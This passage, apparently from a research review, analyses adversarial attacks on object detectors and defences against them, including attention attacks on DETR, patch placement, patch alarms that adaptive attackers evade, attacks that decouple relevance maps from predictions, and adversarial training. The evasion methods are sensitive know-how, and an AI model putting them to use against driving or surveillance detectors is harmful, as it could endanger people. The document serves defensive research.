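| DINO with Swin-L | 56.8 | 56.2 | 4.73 | 1.44 | 1.59 | 9.22 |

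All four targets did more damage than AFOG on DETR-R50, but permutation did slightly less than AFOG on Swin-L. The main scores of 0.97 and 1.44 use the most damaging target for each detector. An attacker who had chosen dispersion in advance would have reduced Swin-L's score only to 4.73.

The attack did more damage to DETR-R50 with a quarter of the bound or half the rounds than AFOG did with the full bound and all ten rounds.

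Jayasundara and colleagues also applied dispersion to eight detectors and beat AFOG on seven. Their comparison leaves out AFOG's vanishing variant, which did more damage than dispersion on all six versions of DINO they tested. EVA's score, for example, fell to 4.1 under the vanishing variant and 11.56 under dispersion. Re-ranking did more damage than the vanishing variant on Swin-L, lowering the score to 1.44 compared with 2.4, but the paper gives no re-ranking results for the other five versions. The encoder attack is clearly the strongest of these attacks on the two versions of DETR. For deformable attention, an ordinary loss on the detector's output works about as well or better.

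DETR has six encoder layers, and Jayasundara and colleagues attacked each of them separately with dispersion:

| Layer attacked | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP of DETR-R50 | 3.60 | 4.61 | 7.36 | 3.36 | 2.57 | 0.97 | 1.03 |

The final layer was the best target, which the paper attributes to its direct connection to the decoder. Attacking all six layers at once brought no improvement. The third layer was the hardest to exploit, while attacking the first was already enough to beat AFOG, so effectiveness does not rise steadily with depth.

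Finally, they tested transfer between DETR and DINO, both with a ResNet-50 backbone:

| Direction | AFOG | Encoder attack (dispersion) |
|---|---|---|
| DETR to DINO | 17.81 | 12.19 |
| DINO to DETR | 13.20 | 12.35 |

Without an attack, DINO scores 49.2 and DETR 42.1, so the encoder attack removed 75% and 71% of their mAP, respectively. These scores are more comparable to RAD's than the white-box results are, because the attacker does not have the victim's weights. At half of RAD's bound, both attacks left DETR with less than half of the 27.2 it kept under RAD. But the attacker had a surrogate with the same type of backbone as the victim and a similar encoder, while RAD had no such surrogate. The paper does not test transfer to a detector with another backbone or to one without an encoder.

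### Whether attention failure causes detection failure

Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention itself, because detection collapses under four very different targets but not under random noise. They also cite a proof that dot-product attention has no general limit on how much its output can change for a given change in input, though they note that this describes the worst case rather than any particular perturbation.

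AFOG's failures seem to support the same conclusion. Yahn and colleagues show a successful attack on a photograph of an elephant, in which a cell on the elephant at first attended to the rest of the animal but no longer did by the eighth round. In the two failed attacks on DETR, the attention kept its structure and the detector still found the objects.

However, the perturbation changes pixels, which reach the encoder only through the backbone. To change a logit, the attack has to change the features from which the encoder computes the queries and keys. The same features supply the values in step 3 and pass directly to the next stage in step 4. Damaged features could therefore spoil both the attention and the detections, even if the changed attention did not itself harm the detections.

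The test with random noise does not rule this out. It shows that the perturbation has to be carefully computed, but a carefully computed attack on the features would also pass. The four targets do not rule it out either, because the attack has to alter the features to reach any of them.

Several results suggest that damaged features play a large part. An attack on the first encoder layer reduced DETR-R50 to 3.60. That layer computes its logits directly from the backbone's features and the cells' positions, so attacking it is very close to attacking the backbone. The perturbations also transferred between DETR and DINO, which compute attention differently but have the same type of backbone. AFOG did similar damage to YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, which have no encoder attention to disrupt.

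The effect of dispersion on DINO is particularly hard to explain by attention alone. If a cell on a dog reads from four positions on the dog, it should still get information about the dog when those positions have equal weights. Yet dispersion reduced Swin-L's score from 56.8 to 4.73. The perturbation probably also moved the reading positions or damaged the features there.

Nazeri and colleagues found that encoder attention also shrinks under attacks that do not target it. In their example photograph, the attention map of DETR's last encoder layer outlined the whole object when the image was clean. The highlighted area shrank under projected gradient descent and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and it shrank most under their own attack, which adds losses from the intermediate decoder layers. But over the whole dataset, their attack reduced DETR-R50's score only to 8.4, while the stronger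 setting of projected gradient descent reduced it to 7.0. One photograph is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the attack that shrinks attention most also does the most damage.

Some evidence also suggests that attention plays a separate role. With the same bound and number of rounds, the encoder attack left DETR-R50 at 0.97, compared with 4.1 for AFOG. Attacking the final layer also worked better than attacking the first. Encoder logits are therefore a very good target on DETR, but this doesn't show that they cause the failure. Changing them may just be an efficient way to find a perturbation that ruins the features.

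No experiment in either paper distinguishes between the two explanations. Jayasundara and colleagues leave it to future work to explain the underlying reasons and how corrupted attention leads to wrong predictions.

A direct test would exchange parts of two runs of DETR-R50. The researcher would run the detector on a clean photograph and on its attacked version, and save the backbone features and the attention weights of all six encoder layers from both runs. Two further runs would combine the clean features with the attacked weights, and the attacked features with the clean weights. In these runs, the encoder would use the saved weights instead of computing its own, and the decoder would work as usual. The two explanations predict different scores:

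| Backbone features | Attention weights | mAP if attention is the cause | mAP if features are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| clean | attacked | close to 1 | close to 42 |
| attacked | clean | close to 42 | close to 1 |
| attacked | attacked | 0.97 | 0.97 |

If both mixed runs scored close to 1, either kind of damage alone would be enough to break the detector. If both scored well, the failure would require both kinds together. For DINO, the researcher would also have to swap the reading positions separately from the weights.

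Two simpler tests would also help. The first gives the cells on each object equal weights in the final encoder layer while DETR processes a clean photograph. Dispersion is meant to produce exactly these weights, so a score far above 0.97 would mean that the real attack has some further effect. The second runs the attacked photographs through a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. This detector has no encoder attention, so a large drop in its mAP would have to come from the features.

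### Encoder attention and relevance

Even if broken attention causes DETR to fail, this would not confirm RAD's account of why detectors fail, because encoder attention does not measure relevance. A cell's contribution depends on its value as well as its attention weight. Suppose a cell gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two others, whose values would raise the "dog" score by 0.1 and 2 respectively at full weight. They then contribute 0.07 and 0.6, so the cell with the lower weight contributes almost nine times as much.

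An attention row also isn't tied to a class. The weights of a cell on the dog are the same whether someone wants to explain "dog", "cat" or the left edge of the box, while a relevance map has to start from one of these outputs. A picture of the weights, usually averaged over several heads, also doesn't show that step 4 lets a cell keep its own features regardless of the weights, or that the backbone has already mixed information from many pixels into each cell.

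The attention and the relevance map can therefore change independently. An attack could redirect a cell's attention from one part of a plain wall to another, where the values are almost the same, and leave the detection and its relevance map nearly unchanged. It could also alter the relevance map by changing the values and leaving the attention weights alone.

Running RAD with DETR as the surrogate would first require propagation rules for the encoder and decoder. RAD's positive-weight rule divides relevance according to learned weights, which are the same for every image. In attention, both the weights and the values depend on the image, so a rule would have to specify how to divide relevance between them. Neither Yahn and colleagues nor Jayasundara and colleagues compute relevance maps, and their comparisons with RAD use the scores from Wang and colleagues.

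## Heat maps for placing adversarial patches and for finding them

RAD and the attacks on transformers spread a faint change over the whole image, which is hard to achieve on a real street. An adversarial patch is more practical because it covers only a small area and can change the pixels there by any amount, so an attacker can print it and hold it up to a camera. Researchers have used relevance maps, which papers on patches usually call heat maps, to choose where to put a patch. This works only if the map of a clean image shows where the detector is vulnerable. They have also used the maps to find patches in an image, which works only if the map of the attacked image shows what made the detector fail.

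### Choosing a position

In *Object Hider*, Zhao, Yan and Wei (2020) combined relevance maps from several detectors to decide where to place patches. They developed the method for a competition in which teams had to make four detectors report fewer boxes while altering as few pixels as possible. The teams had the weights of YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, but not of the other two.

Zhao and colleagues use a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and features cell by cell, which preserves their positions. Each box has its own map. To balance the maps before adding them up, they rescale each one to the same average and spread, then multiply it by the square root of the box's area. A box of 100 by 100 pixels therefore has five times the weight of a box of 20 by 20, although its area is 25 times as large. The patches go where the combined map is brightest. The map determines only their position,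 and an ordinary attack on the boxes' confidence scores produces their pattern. RAD, by contrast, uses its map as the loss.

The team also tried a method without relevance maps. They briefly attacked the whole image on each detector, recorded where the perturbation was largest, and chose the positions by a vote across the detectors.

The competition scored each image and detector with the formula

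score = (2 − altered pixels / 5,000) × share of boxes removed

If patches covering 2,500 pixels reduce the number of boxes from 10 to 2, the score is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The totals were:

| Version | Relevance maps | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,390 | 1,507 |
| Adding patches thinned out to a grid | 1,936 | 2,400 |
| Adding grids and several patch sizes | 2,713 | 3,071 |

The team finished in the top seven of 1,701, but voting beat the relevance maps by 8 to 24%. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the sensitive positions can shift during an attack, and a map of the clean image cannot show that shift.

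Zhao and colleagues did not test random positions, so it is unclear from the scores how much the relevance maps helped. They also give no separate results for the two detectors whose weights they did not have. The formula only counts boxes, so a detector that misses three people and reports three who aren't there would appear unaffected.

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, measured the effect of position much more thoroughly, though only on image classifiers. They moved ready-made patches across ImageNet photographs on a fine grid and recorded a ResNet-50's prediction at each position. One patch, which covered 5% of the image, fooled the classifier in at least one position on 84% of the photographs, compared with 39% when it was placed at random.

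Kimhi and colleagues then used a segmentation network to place the patch on the object, which raised the success rate from 39% to 46% without access to the classifier. They put the average gain over random placement at 8 points, but the gains in their detailed results range from 2 to 7. Some of the gain may come from covering the object, which a plain grey patch would also do. Knowing where the object is therefore helps an attacker a little but does not identify most of the positions where a patch works.

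### Hiding an object from a distance

A patch can hide an object without touching it. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) put a patch in the top-left corner of PASCAL VOC photographs, covering less than 6% of the image. They trained one patch for each object class and tested it only on photographs in which no object of that class overlapped the patch.

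The patches reduced the mAP of YOLOv2, a one-stage detector, from 76.85 to 56.24 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Saha and colleagues ignored false boxes on the patch itself, so these boxes cannot explain the drop. In a related test with a separate patch for each photograph, plain white patches and random noise did no damage.

The effect varied greatly between classes. The score fell from 79.25 to 29.66 for aeroplanes and from 87.59 to 42.07 for trains, but by only 0.27 points for dining tables. On the KITTI driving scenes, it fell from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people.

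The attack is possible because YOLOv2 processes the whole image at once, and its final features for an object also depend on distant parts of the image. This normally helps detection, since a blue sky, for example, makes it more likely that a blurred shape is an aeroplane. Saha and colleagues showed how much the attack depends on these surroundings by shrinking the filters in YOLOv2's later layers to a single cell, so that information could not spread as far. The patches then had no effect, but the detector scored 17 points lower on clean photographs.

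Their main defence keeps the normal filters and trains the detector to rely less on the surroundings. For each box, it computes how strongly the confidence score responds to each cell of an intermediate layer, then scales these values to add up to 1. An extra term in the training loss decreases as more of the total falls inside the box. If 70% lies inside, the term is −0.7, and training pushes it toward −1.

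| Version of YOLOv2 | Clean mAP | mAP with patch | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.6 |
| Trained to limit context | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.3 |
| Trained on photographs with out-of-place objects | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.3 |
| Single-cell filters in the later layers | 59.55 | 59.57 | 0 |

Limiting context during training lowered performance on clean photographs by less than one point and prevented almost half of the damage from patches. Saha and colleagues attacked each version separately, so the patches used on the defended detector were made for it. The remaining loss of 11 points may be due to the way the defence measures context. It uses a gradient, which measures how the score responds to small changes in the pixels, but a patch can change its pixels completely.

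Saha and colleagues modified Grad-CAM to see how much context the detectors used. Grad-CAM's map for one boat highlighted all three boats in the photograph, a problem that Yamauchi later tackled. Their version, DetGrad-CAM, multiplies gradients and features at each position and highlights mainly the boat in question. Zhao and colleagues later used the same formula for each box, although they described their method as the first of its kind for detectors.

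In the examples, DetGrad-CAM highlights less of the surroundings after the defensive training. By itself, this is weak evidence that the detector relies less on context, because the training penalised almost the same gradients that the map uses. The smaller loss under attack is better evidence.

### Patches with high relevance for the class they hide

In *We Can Always Catch You*, Liang, Li and Huang (2021) computed Grad-CAM maps for images of people whom YOLO no longer detected because they were holding an adversarial patch. The patch was often the most relevant part of the image for the class "person", which is surprising for a patch that hides people. A patch that hid a dog was likewise highly relevant for "dog".

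This is possible because YOLO calculates a box's confidence by multiplying its objectness score by its class probability. The patches came from an attack that lowers only objectness. If a box has an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" probability of 0.9, its confidence is 0.81. If a patch lowers the objectness to 0.05, the confidence cannot exceed 0.05, even if the "person" probability rises to 0.99. Liang and colleagues found that the gradients of objectness and the Grad-CAM score pointed in opposite directions for 50.3% of patch pixels, but for only 7.9% of ordinary pixels. They suggest that the patch confuses the detector by creating phantom people in front of the real one, but they did not test this.

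The defence computes the heat map for "person", paints the 15% of pixels with the highest values grey, and runs the detector again. The test used 50 images with a hidden person and 50 unaltered ones. YOLO had missed all 50 hidden people, but with the defence it found 46 of them. It still found the people in all 50 unaltered images. The defence took about 85 milliseconds per image.

The defence paints over part of every image, whether or not there is a patch, so it has no false alarm rate in the usual sense. However, it may cover a real object. The 15% coverage was a compromise. In one example, covering less than 10% left the person hidden from the detector, while covering more than 30% removed too much of the person. A test with 50 easily detected people is weak evidence of how the defence would affect detection of a distant pedestrian, who could fit entirely within the area painted grey.

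Liang and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it. They adjusted the 50 patches to reduce their Grad-CAM scores by about 70% while still lowering objectness. Twenty-eight of the adjusted patches evaded the defence, so the share of hidden people it recovered fell from 92% to 44%.

They therefore designed a second method that does not use a relevance map. It runs the detector on a small part of the image that probably shows a person, then gradually enlarges this part. If YOLO can detect a person from the upper body alone, it normally still detects them when the legs come into view. If YOLO stops detecting the person as the region grows, the added area probably contains a patch.

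This method caught 48 of the 50 original patches and 47 of the 50 adjusted ones, with no false alarms on 100 unaltered images. It also caught all 20 examples of another attack, which prints the pattern on a T-shirt. It took about 1.5 seconds per image, which is too slow to check every frame of a video. Zero false alarms in 100 images is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, or nearly one false alarm per second at 30 frames per second. The adjusted patches were designed to evade the Grad-CAM defence, so catching them does not show that the second method would withstand an attacker who targeted it.

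### Finding patches in driving video

A vehicle's camera gives the defender an extra source of information, because a car that was visible half a second ago should usually still be there. ADAV, the defence that Mu (2024) proposed in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, uses this in four steps:

1. Compare the detector's raw output for the current frame with its output from half a second earlier.
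2. If the mean squared difference is below a threshold, accept the current detections.
3. Otherwise, compute how strongly each pixel affects the difference, and add up the values within small squares of 20 by 20 pixels.
4. Paint over the squares with unusually high totals and run the detector again.

The map in step 3 explains a change between two frames instead of a class score. This avoids a problem with hidden objects, which leave no box in the final output for an ordinary relevance map to explain. The difference in step 1 averaged 25.5 for clean frames and 46.9 when a patch appeared between the two frames.

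Mu tested ADAV with YOLOv5s on 100 clean driving videos and 100 copies with a moving patch added digitally. The first stage, which decides whether there is a patch, had the following results. Patch size is relative to the size used in training the patch.

| Patch size | Attacked frames detected (%) | Alarms that were correct (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 95 | 83 | 88 |
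| Below 0.8 | 52 | 71 | 67 |

Mu does not give the share of clean frames that triggered an alarm, but the first row implies roughly a fifth. Most of these alarms probably did little harm, since the second stage paints over only squares that stand out. With ADAV, the detector's mAP50 fell from 46 to 44 on clean video and rose from 22 to 36 on attacked video, recovering more than half of the points lost to the patch. The best competing defence in the test, which smooths areas with strong local contrasts, reached 30 on attacked video but only 38 on clean video.

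Without a defence, the detector processed 63 frames per second on Mu's graphics card. With ADAV, it processed 56 on clean video but only 20 on attacked video. The test videos run at 30 frames per second, so the defence would fall behind the camera when a patch was in view.

Mu did not test patches designed to evade ADAV. An attacker might not need a special patch, because ADAV treats the output of every frame that passes the first stage as a clean reference. A patch on a road sign usually comes into view small and then grows. ADAV misses almost half of the frames with small patches, so its reference may already include the patch's effect by the time the patch is large. The patches in the test videos changed size gradually, but they appeared from one frame to the next, which gave the first stage an abrupt change to detect and made them an easier test than patches that approach from a distance.

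### Attackers who know about the alarm

Patch detection rates can be very misleading when the attackers don't know about the defence. Saha and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise photographs with a patch, and it identified 98.3% of them. When they trained new patches to fool this network as well as YOLOv2, it identified only 5.5%. The new patches were almost as harmful, reducing YOLOv2's mAP to 57.66, compared with 56.24 for the original patches.

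An alarm that uses relevance maps does not have to fail this badly, at least for classifiers. The defence in *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) finds the most relevant square of an image and copies it into unimportant areas of two other images. It reports a patch if the classifier gives both of these images the same label as the original. Part of a dog copied into the corner of a kitchen scene will usually not make the classifier report a dog, but a patch trained to work on any image will still force the attacker's chosen label.

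Across four datasets, Jujutsu detected an average of 96% of attacked images and raised false alarms on 3.3% of clean ones. The false alarm rate ranged from zero for faces to about 9% for a set of ten object classes. Reconstructing the suspicious area and classifying the image again reduced the rate on ImageNet to 1.7%. SentiNet, an older defence that also uses relevance maps, detected 73% of attacks on ImageNet, with a false alarm rate of 7.7%.

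Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman then trained patches to force a label while keeping the relevance map's values in the patch area close to zero. The attack's success rate dropped from 99% to 4.9%. They attribute the drop to a conflict between the two goals, since a patch cannot dominate the output while having little influence on it. The result may overstate the defence's strength, because they had to shorten the training considerably. Even the shortened training took about 18 days for one patch, and an attacker with more computing power might do better.

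The conflict was much weaker in Liang and colleagues' test, where 28 of 50 adjusted patches evaded the Grad-CAM defence. This is probably because their map explained the probability of "person" while the attack lowered objectness, so an attacker could change one without the other. In Jujutsu, by contrast, the map explains the label the attacker wants to force. A map-based alarm for detectors should therefore use a map that explains the output the attack has to change, such as objectness or the final confidence score.

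Jujutsu would be hard to adapt to detectors. Its copying step depends on the patch forcing a particular label, and an extension to attacks without a chosen label had very limited success. Hiding an object resembles an attack without a chosen label, because the attacker only needs the correct detection to disappear.

### Changing the map but not the prediction

Alarms of this kind assume that the relevance map reflects the cause of a prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that an attacker can change the map of an image classifier without changing the prediction. With x for the image, δ for the perturbation, I for the relevance map and D for the difference between two maps, the attack looks for the perturbation that does the following:

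maximise D( I(x), I(x + δ) )

subject to: no value of δ exceeds ε in size, and the predicted class stays the same

Ghorbani and colleagues tried three definitions of D. The first increases as the pixels that were originally most relevant lose relevance. The second measures how far the map's centre of mass moves, so D is 50 if the centre moves 30 pixels right and 40 down. The third increases as relevance gathers in an area chosen by the attacker.

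They tested the first two on 512 ImageNet photographs that the classifier SqueezeNet had labelled correctly. The maps came from three explanation methods, including DeepLIFT, which is related to LRP. The attacks never changed the label and hardly changed the confidence, but they changed the maps greatly. With the third version, they moved the relevance for "trailer truck" from the truck to a cloud above it, while SqueezeNet still classified the image correctly. A smaller test on 100 images also succeeded against a method that uses the same positive-weight rule as RAD.

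Even random noise disturbed the fine detail of the maps. With noise bounded at 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most relevant pixels stayed in the top 1,000. An alarm that compared maps pixel by pixel would therefore react to harmless noise. The overall shape of the maps changed much less, so smoothing a map or adding up its values within squares, as Jujutsu and ADAV do, should make an alarm more stable.

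Ghorbani and colleagues point out that these results do not mean the explanation methods are faulty. A gradient map shows how the classifier responds to small changes around one image. If the classifier responds differently around the altered image, the map should change too. The instability is then a property of the network, and the map can describe it correctly.

However, a defence that paints over relevant pixels does so whether or not the map is correct. An attacker could in principle raise the relevance of a real pedestrian until the defence covers the pedestrian instead of the patch. Liang and colleagues tested only patches that lower their own relevance, not patches that shift it onto something else.

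### Changing the prediction but not the map

The reverse attack is a more direct threat to an alarm, because it makes a wrong prediction look well founded. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, combined both goals in one loss:

minimise −log p(c) + λ · ‖ I(x) − m ‖²

subject to: no pixel value moves further than ε from the original

Here p(c) is the probability of the wrong class the attacker wants, and m is the desired map, usually that of the original image. The first term falls from 4.6 to 0.01 as the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.99. The second term grows with the difference between the current map and the desired one, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

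Zhang and colleagues attacked two classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs each. They used four explanation methods. One uses gradients, and another uses feature maps, as Grad-CAM does. The third, RTS, is a network trained to predict the heat map, and the fourth, MASK, searches for the parts of an image whose removal lowers the class score. The attack made the classifiers predict the attacker's chosen class in 96% to 100% of cases, with an average confidence of at least 0.98.

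To compare the maps, they marked the most relevant area in each one and calculated the IoU between the original and attacked areas. The average was above 0.5 for all four methods. For ResNet-50, the results for two of the methods were:

| Explanation method | IoU after ordinary projected gradient descent | IoU after the combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| RTS | 0.29 | 0.93 |

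An ordinary attack therefore changes the map enough to be detected, but an attacker can largely prevent this. The combined attack also worked on a classifier for skin lesions, with IoUs above 0.62. Zhang and colleagues count a map as plausible if its IoU is above 0.5, a threshold they borrowed from object detection. A person or an automatic alarm might still reject a map that meets this threshold.

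The attacker needs the classifier's weights and full knowledge of the explanation method. Zhang and colleagues found that a perturbation that preserves one kind of map often fails to preserve another, so they suggest using several explanation methods together. This would make the attack harder, although an attacker who knew the combination could try to include all the maps in the loss.

Relevance maps should be better at finding patches than at finding perturbations like RAD's. A faint perturbation can spread over the whole image, including the object, so the map can stay on the object while the class changes. All of a patch's influence has to come from one small area that previously showed something else. This difference would explain the apparent conflict between these results and Jujutsu's, where patches designed to evade the map almost always failed.

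### The same separation in detectors

The two attacks on classifiers also weaken RAD's explanation of why detectors fail, because a disrupted map was neither sufficient nor necessary for a wrong prediction. Maps and predictions may still usually change together, as they did under ordinary projected gradient descent. SGLRP maps might also be harder to change independently of the prediction than maps from the methods tested, since SGLRP starts from the class probabilities.

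AFOG, AugTrans and the encoder attack by Jayasundara and colleagues do not settle the question for detectors, because their losses do not include a relevance map. Liang and colleagues' adjusted patches come closer to a detector version of the combined attack, since they hide a person while making the Grad-CAM map less suspicious. But the adjustment only lowers the patch's relevance and is not designed to restore the original map.

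A full test on detectors would have to treat wrong labels and missing objects separately. If an attack changes "pedestrian" to "dog", the detector still outputs a box to explain. The relevance map for that box could stay on the pedestrian, and an engineer who checked it would find nothing unusual. If the attack removes the box, the defender first has to choose an output to explain, such as the objectness score where the pedestrian stood in the previous frame. The attacker would have to lower that output without changing its map, which is closer to the conflict that made the patches fail against Jujutsu.

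## What hardening achieves and what attack scores say about systems in use

Adversarial training, the most common defence, makes detectors harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. Developers attack the detector while they train it, and it learns from the altered images. They have to choose which loss to attack, because a detector has a classification loss for wrong labels and a localisation loss for misplaced boxes, while a classifier has only one obvious loss.

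### Training on attacked images

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, made the first attempt to train detectors this way. They found that the two losses often push a pixel in different directions, so an attack on their sum can be a weak compromise. Their method therefore attacks each loss separately:

1. Make two altered copies of a training photograph, one that raises the classification loss and one that raises the localisation loss. Each takes a single gradient step within the bound.
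2. Compute the detector's total loss on both copies.
3. Keep the copy with the higher total and adjust the weights to lower it.

In symbols, with θ for the detector's weights and L for the total loss, training looks for

min over θ of max( L(θ, x_cls), L(θ, x_loc) )

If the first copy has a total loss of 5 and the second a total loss of 4, the detector learns from the first.

Zhang and Wang tested the method on SSD with PASCAL VOC photographs, a bound of 8 and an IoU threshold of 0.5. The columns after the clean score show the mAP under three attacks.

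| Attack used in training | Clean | Classification loss | Localisation loss | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Classification loss | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 |
| Localisation loss | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| Sum of both | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| Worse of the two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 |

The hardening method lowered the detector's clean mAP on COCO from 39.8 to 27.8. The hardened detector still lost a further 16 to 20 points under these attacks. Small objects and classes that look alike remained difficult.

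### Stronger tests of the same defences

Li and colleagues retested several hardened detectors with the same bound of 8 but smaller steps. Earlier tests had used steps of 8, as large as the bound, so a pixel that started at its original value could only be at −8, 0 or +8 relative to that value. With steps of 2, the attack can also reach values in between.

The smaller steps removed most of the apparent differences between training methods. An SSD that Li and colleagues trained with Zhang and Wang's method scored 19.6 under an attack on the classification loss, compared with 20.7 for plain adversarial training on the sum of the losses.

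RobustDet, a 2022 defence, judges whether an image is under attack and adjusts its filters accordingly. Its developers reported a score of 41.5 under an attack on the classification loss, but Li and colleagues measured 0.7 with their smaller steps, less than the 1.3 of an undefended SSD. The part that recognises attacks worked only for large changes, and many small steps could get past it. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* still ranks RobustDet above adversarial training, based on the developers' figures.

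Li and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence by computing the gradient through the complete hardened detector. A defence tested only against attacks computed on other models, or with one step size, may be no better than RobustDet.

### Robust backbones

Li and colleagues started with a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet, whereas developers usually apply adversarial training only when they train the whole detector. They then trained the whole detector on attacked images, updating the backbone's weights at a tenth of the normal rate to preserve what it had learned.

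The table shows their results for Faster R-CNN on COCO, with an IoU threshold of 0.5. The attack raises the classification loss with a bound of 4.

| Version of Faster R-CNN | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | 62.2 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial training, ordinary ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 18.6 |
| Adversarial training, robust ResNet-50 | 49.3 | 25.5 |
| Adversarial training, robust ConvNeXt-T | 55.4 | 32.4 |
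| The same with a larger backbone and a smaller head | 56.5 | 33.3 |

The robust backbone improved both scores. In a separate test on PASCAL VOC, Li and colleagues trained the robust backbone at the full learning rate, and Faster R-CNN's score under attack dropped from 32.2 to 21.2. The score was still 30.0 when they froze the backbone. Most of the resistance therefore came from what the backbone had learned on ImageNet.

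The rest of the detector mattered much less. With the same robust ResNet-50, Faster R-CNN, FCOS and the transformer detector DN-DETR scored between 25.2 and 27.7 under attack. Li and colleagues suggest that a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, so it is best suppressed early. This also fits the evidence that perturbations transfer most easily between detectors with similar backbones.

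Even the best version lost 41% of its score at a quarter of RAD's bound. On the stricter COCO average, it scored 30.0 for large objects under attack but only 7.8 for small ones. Most errors were missed objects and false detections in the background.

### Newer defences

*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) limits how strongly a detector can react to a small change in its input. If a network has a Lipschitz constant L, changing its input by a distance d changes its output by at most L × d. The constants of successive layers multiply, so two layers with constants of 2 and 3 can magnify a change up to sixfold. LipSSD, a version of SSD, keeps nearly every layer's constant at 1. One pooling layer has a constant of 3, and the part that predicts the boxes has no limit, so the design does not guarantee correct detections.

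LipSSD with adversarial training scored up to 15 points higher on PASCAL VOC than an SSD with adversarial training alone, under attacks that were not used to train either one. The attacks used the tested detector's weights and ran for 40 to 100 rounds.

This gain can't be compared directly with Li and colleagues' results, because Lébé and colleagues limit the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. One of their examples uses a length of 2 on the 0 to 1 scale. A colour image of 300 by 300 pixels, the usual input for SSD, has 270,000 values. Changing each value by 8 on the 0 to 255 scale would give a length of about 16, so a length of 2, spread evenly, changes each value by only about 1. An attacker could instead concentrate the change in a few places. The method is also not yet available for transformer detectors, because limiting the Lipschitz constant of self-attention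 is an open problem.

With patches, too, it matters whether the attacker can respond to the defence. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes several rounds of training a patch, hardening YOLOv10 against it, and then training a new patch on the hardened detector. Patches from later rounds also worked better on other detectors, and the study concludes that adversarial training alone is not enough. *IPG* (2025) likewise separates the very high scores on patches used in training from scores on patches computed afterwards. Only the scores on later patches show whether the detector has become more robust or has merely learned to ignore particular patches.

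Hardening one model may also help attackers fool other models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that, with a perturbation bound of 16, adversarially trained classifiers were better surrogates than ordinary ones, meaning that attacks built on them transferred better to other models. If this also holds for detectors, publishing a robust backbone would give attackers a better surrogate.

### Hardened detectors and RAD

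Zhang and Wang's work predates RAD, and neither Li and colleagues nor Lébé and colleagues tested their detectors against RAD or AOCO. The closest evidence is a transfer test by Li and colleagues. Their Faster R-CNN with the robust ResNet-50 scored 49.3 on clean images, 25.5 under an attack computed on that same detector, and about 34 to 35 under attacks computed on hardened detectors with a ConvNeXt backbone. This suggests that hardening would also weaken RAD, but the perturbation bound in the test was 4, and RAD's is 16.

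The missing test would not be difficult, since Li and colleagues have published their trained detectors and anyone can run them on AOCO. A harder test would be to run RAD on the hardened detectors themselves.

### Cleaning the image or the features

Some defences try to remove the perturbation instead of retraining the detector to withstand it. Input purification cleans the image before it reaches the detector, while feature denoising filters the features inside the network. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, a September 2026 preprint by Zhu, Ming and colleagues, compares both methods with adversarial training.

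The CamoShift attack targets detectors that combine an ordinary camera with an infrared one. It puts a camouflaged patch on an object and moves the object slightly to one side in the infrared image, so that its position differs between the two images. An attack succeeds only if the detector misses the object in both positions.

On DroneVehicle, a collection of aerial photographs, CamoShift hid 78.4% of the objects from an undefended YOLOv8. Adversarial training reduced this to 52.1%, but feature denoising only to 73.3% and input purification only to 74.5%. One likely reason is that neither cleaning method is designed to move an object back to its correct position. So the results may not apply to faint perturbations like RAD's, although cleaning also did little to protect classifiers against DAmageNet.

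Even the result for adversarial training may be too favourable. The 78.4% matches the success rate of a patch computed on another detector, COMO, and tested on YOLOv8. A patch computed on YOLOv8 itself succeeded in 88.9% of cases. The researchers do not say in the main text whether they computed new patches for each defence, so an attacker who did might hide more than 52.1% of the objects.

### Control over the pixels

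A low mAP on altered image files indicates a danger on the road only if several other conditions hold. One is that the attacker can change what the detector receives. RAD, AFOG and OSFD change an image after the camera has taken it, so to use them against a live camera, an attacker would need access to the connection between the camera and the detector.

*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* illustrates such an attack with frames from a surveillance camera. The attack changes the pixels inside the detected boxes until the detector finds nothing or the distortion reaches a chosen limit. Someone able to alter the frames could also replace the video with an old recording. Faint perturbations are a more realistic threat where people supply the image files themselves, for example when they upload photographs to a website that screens them automatically.

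### Printed patches in driving scenes

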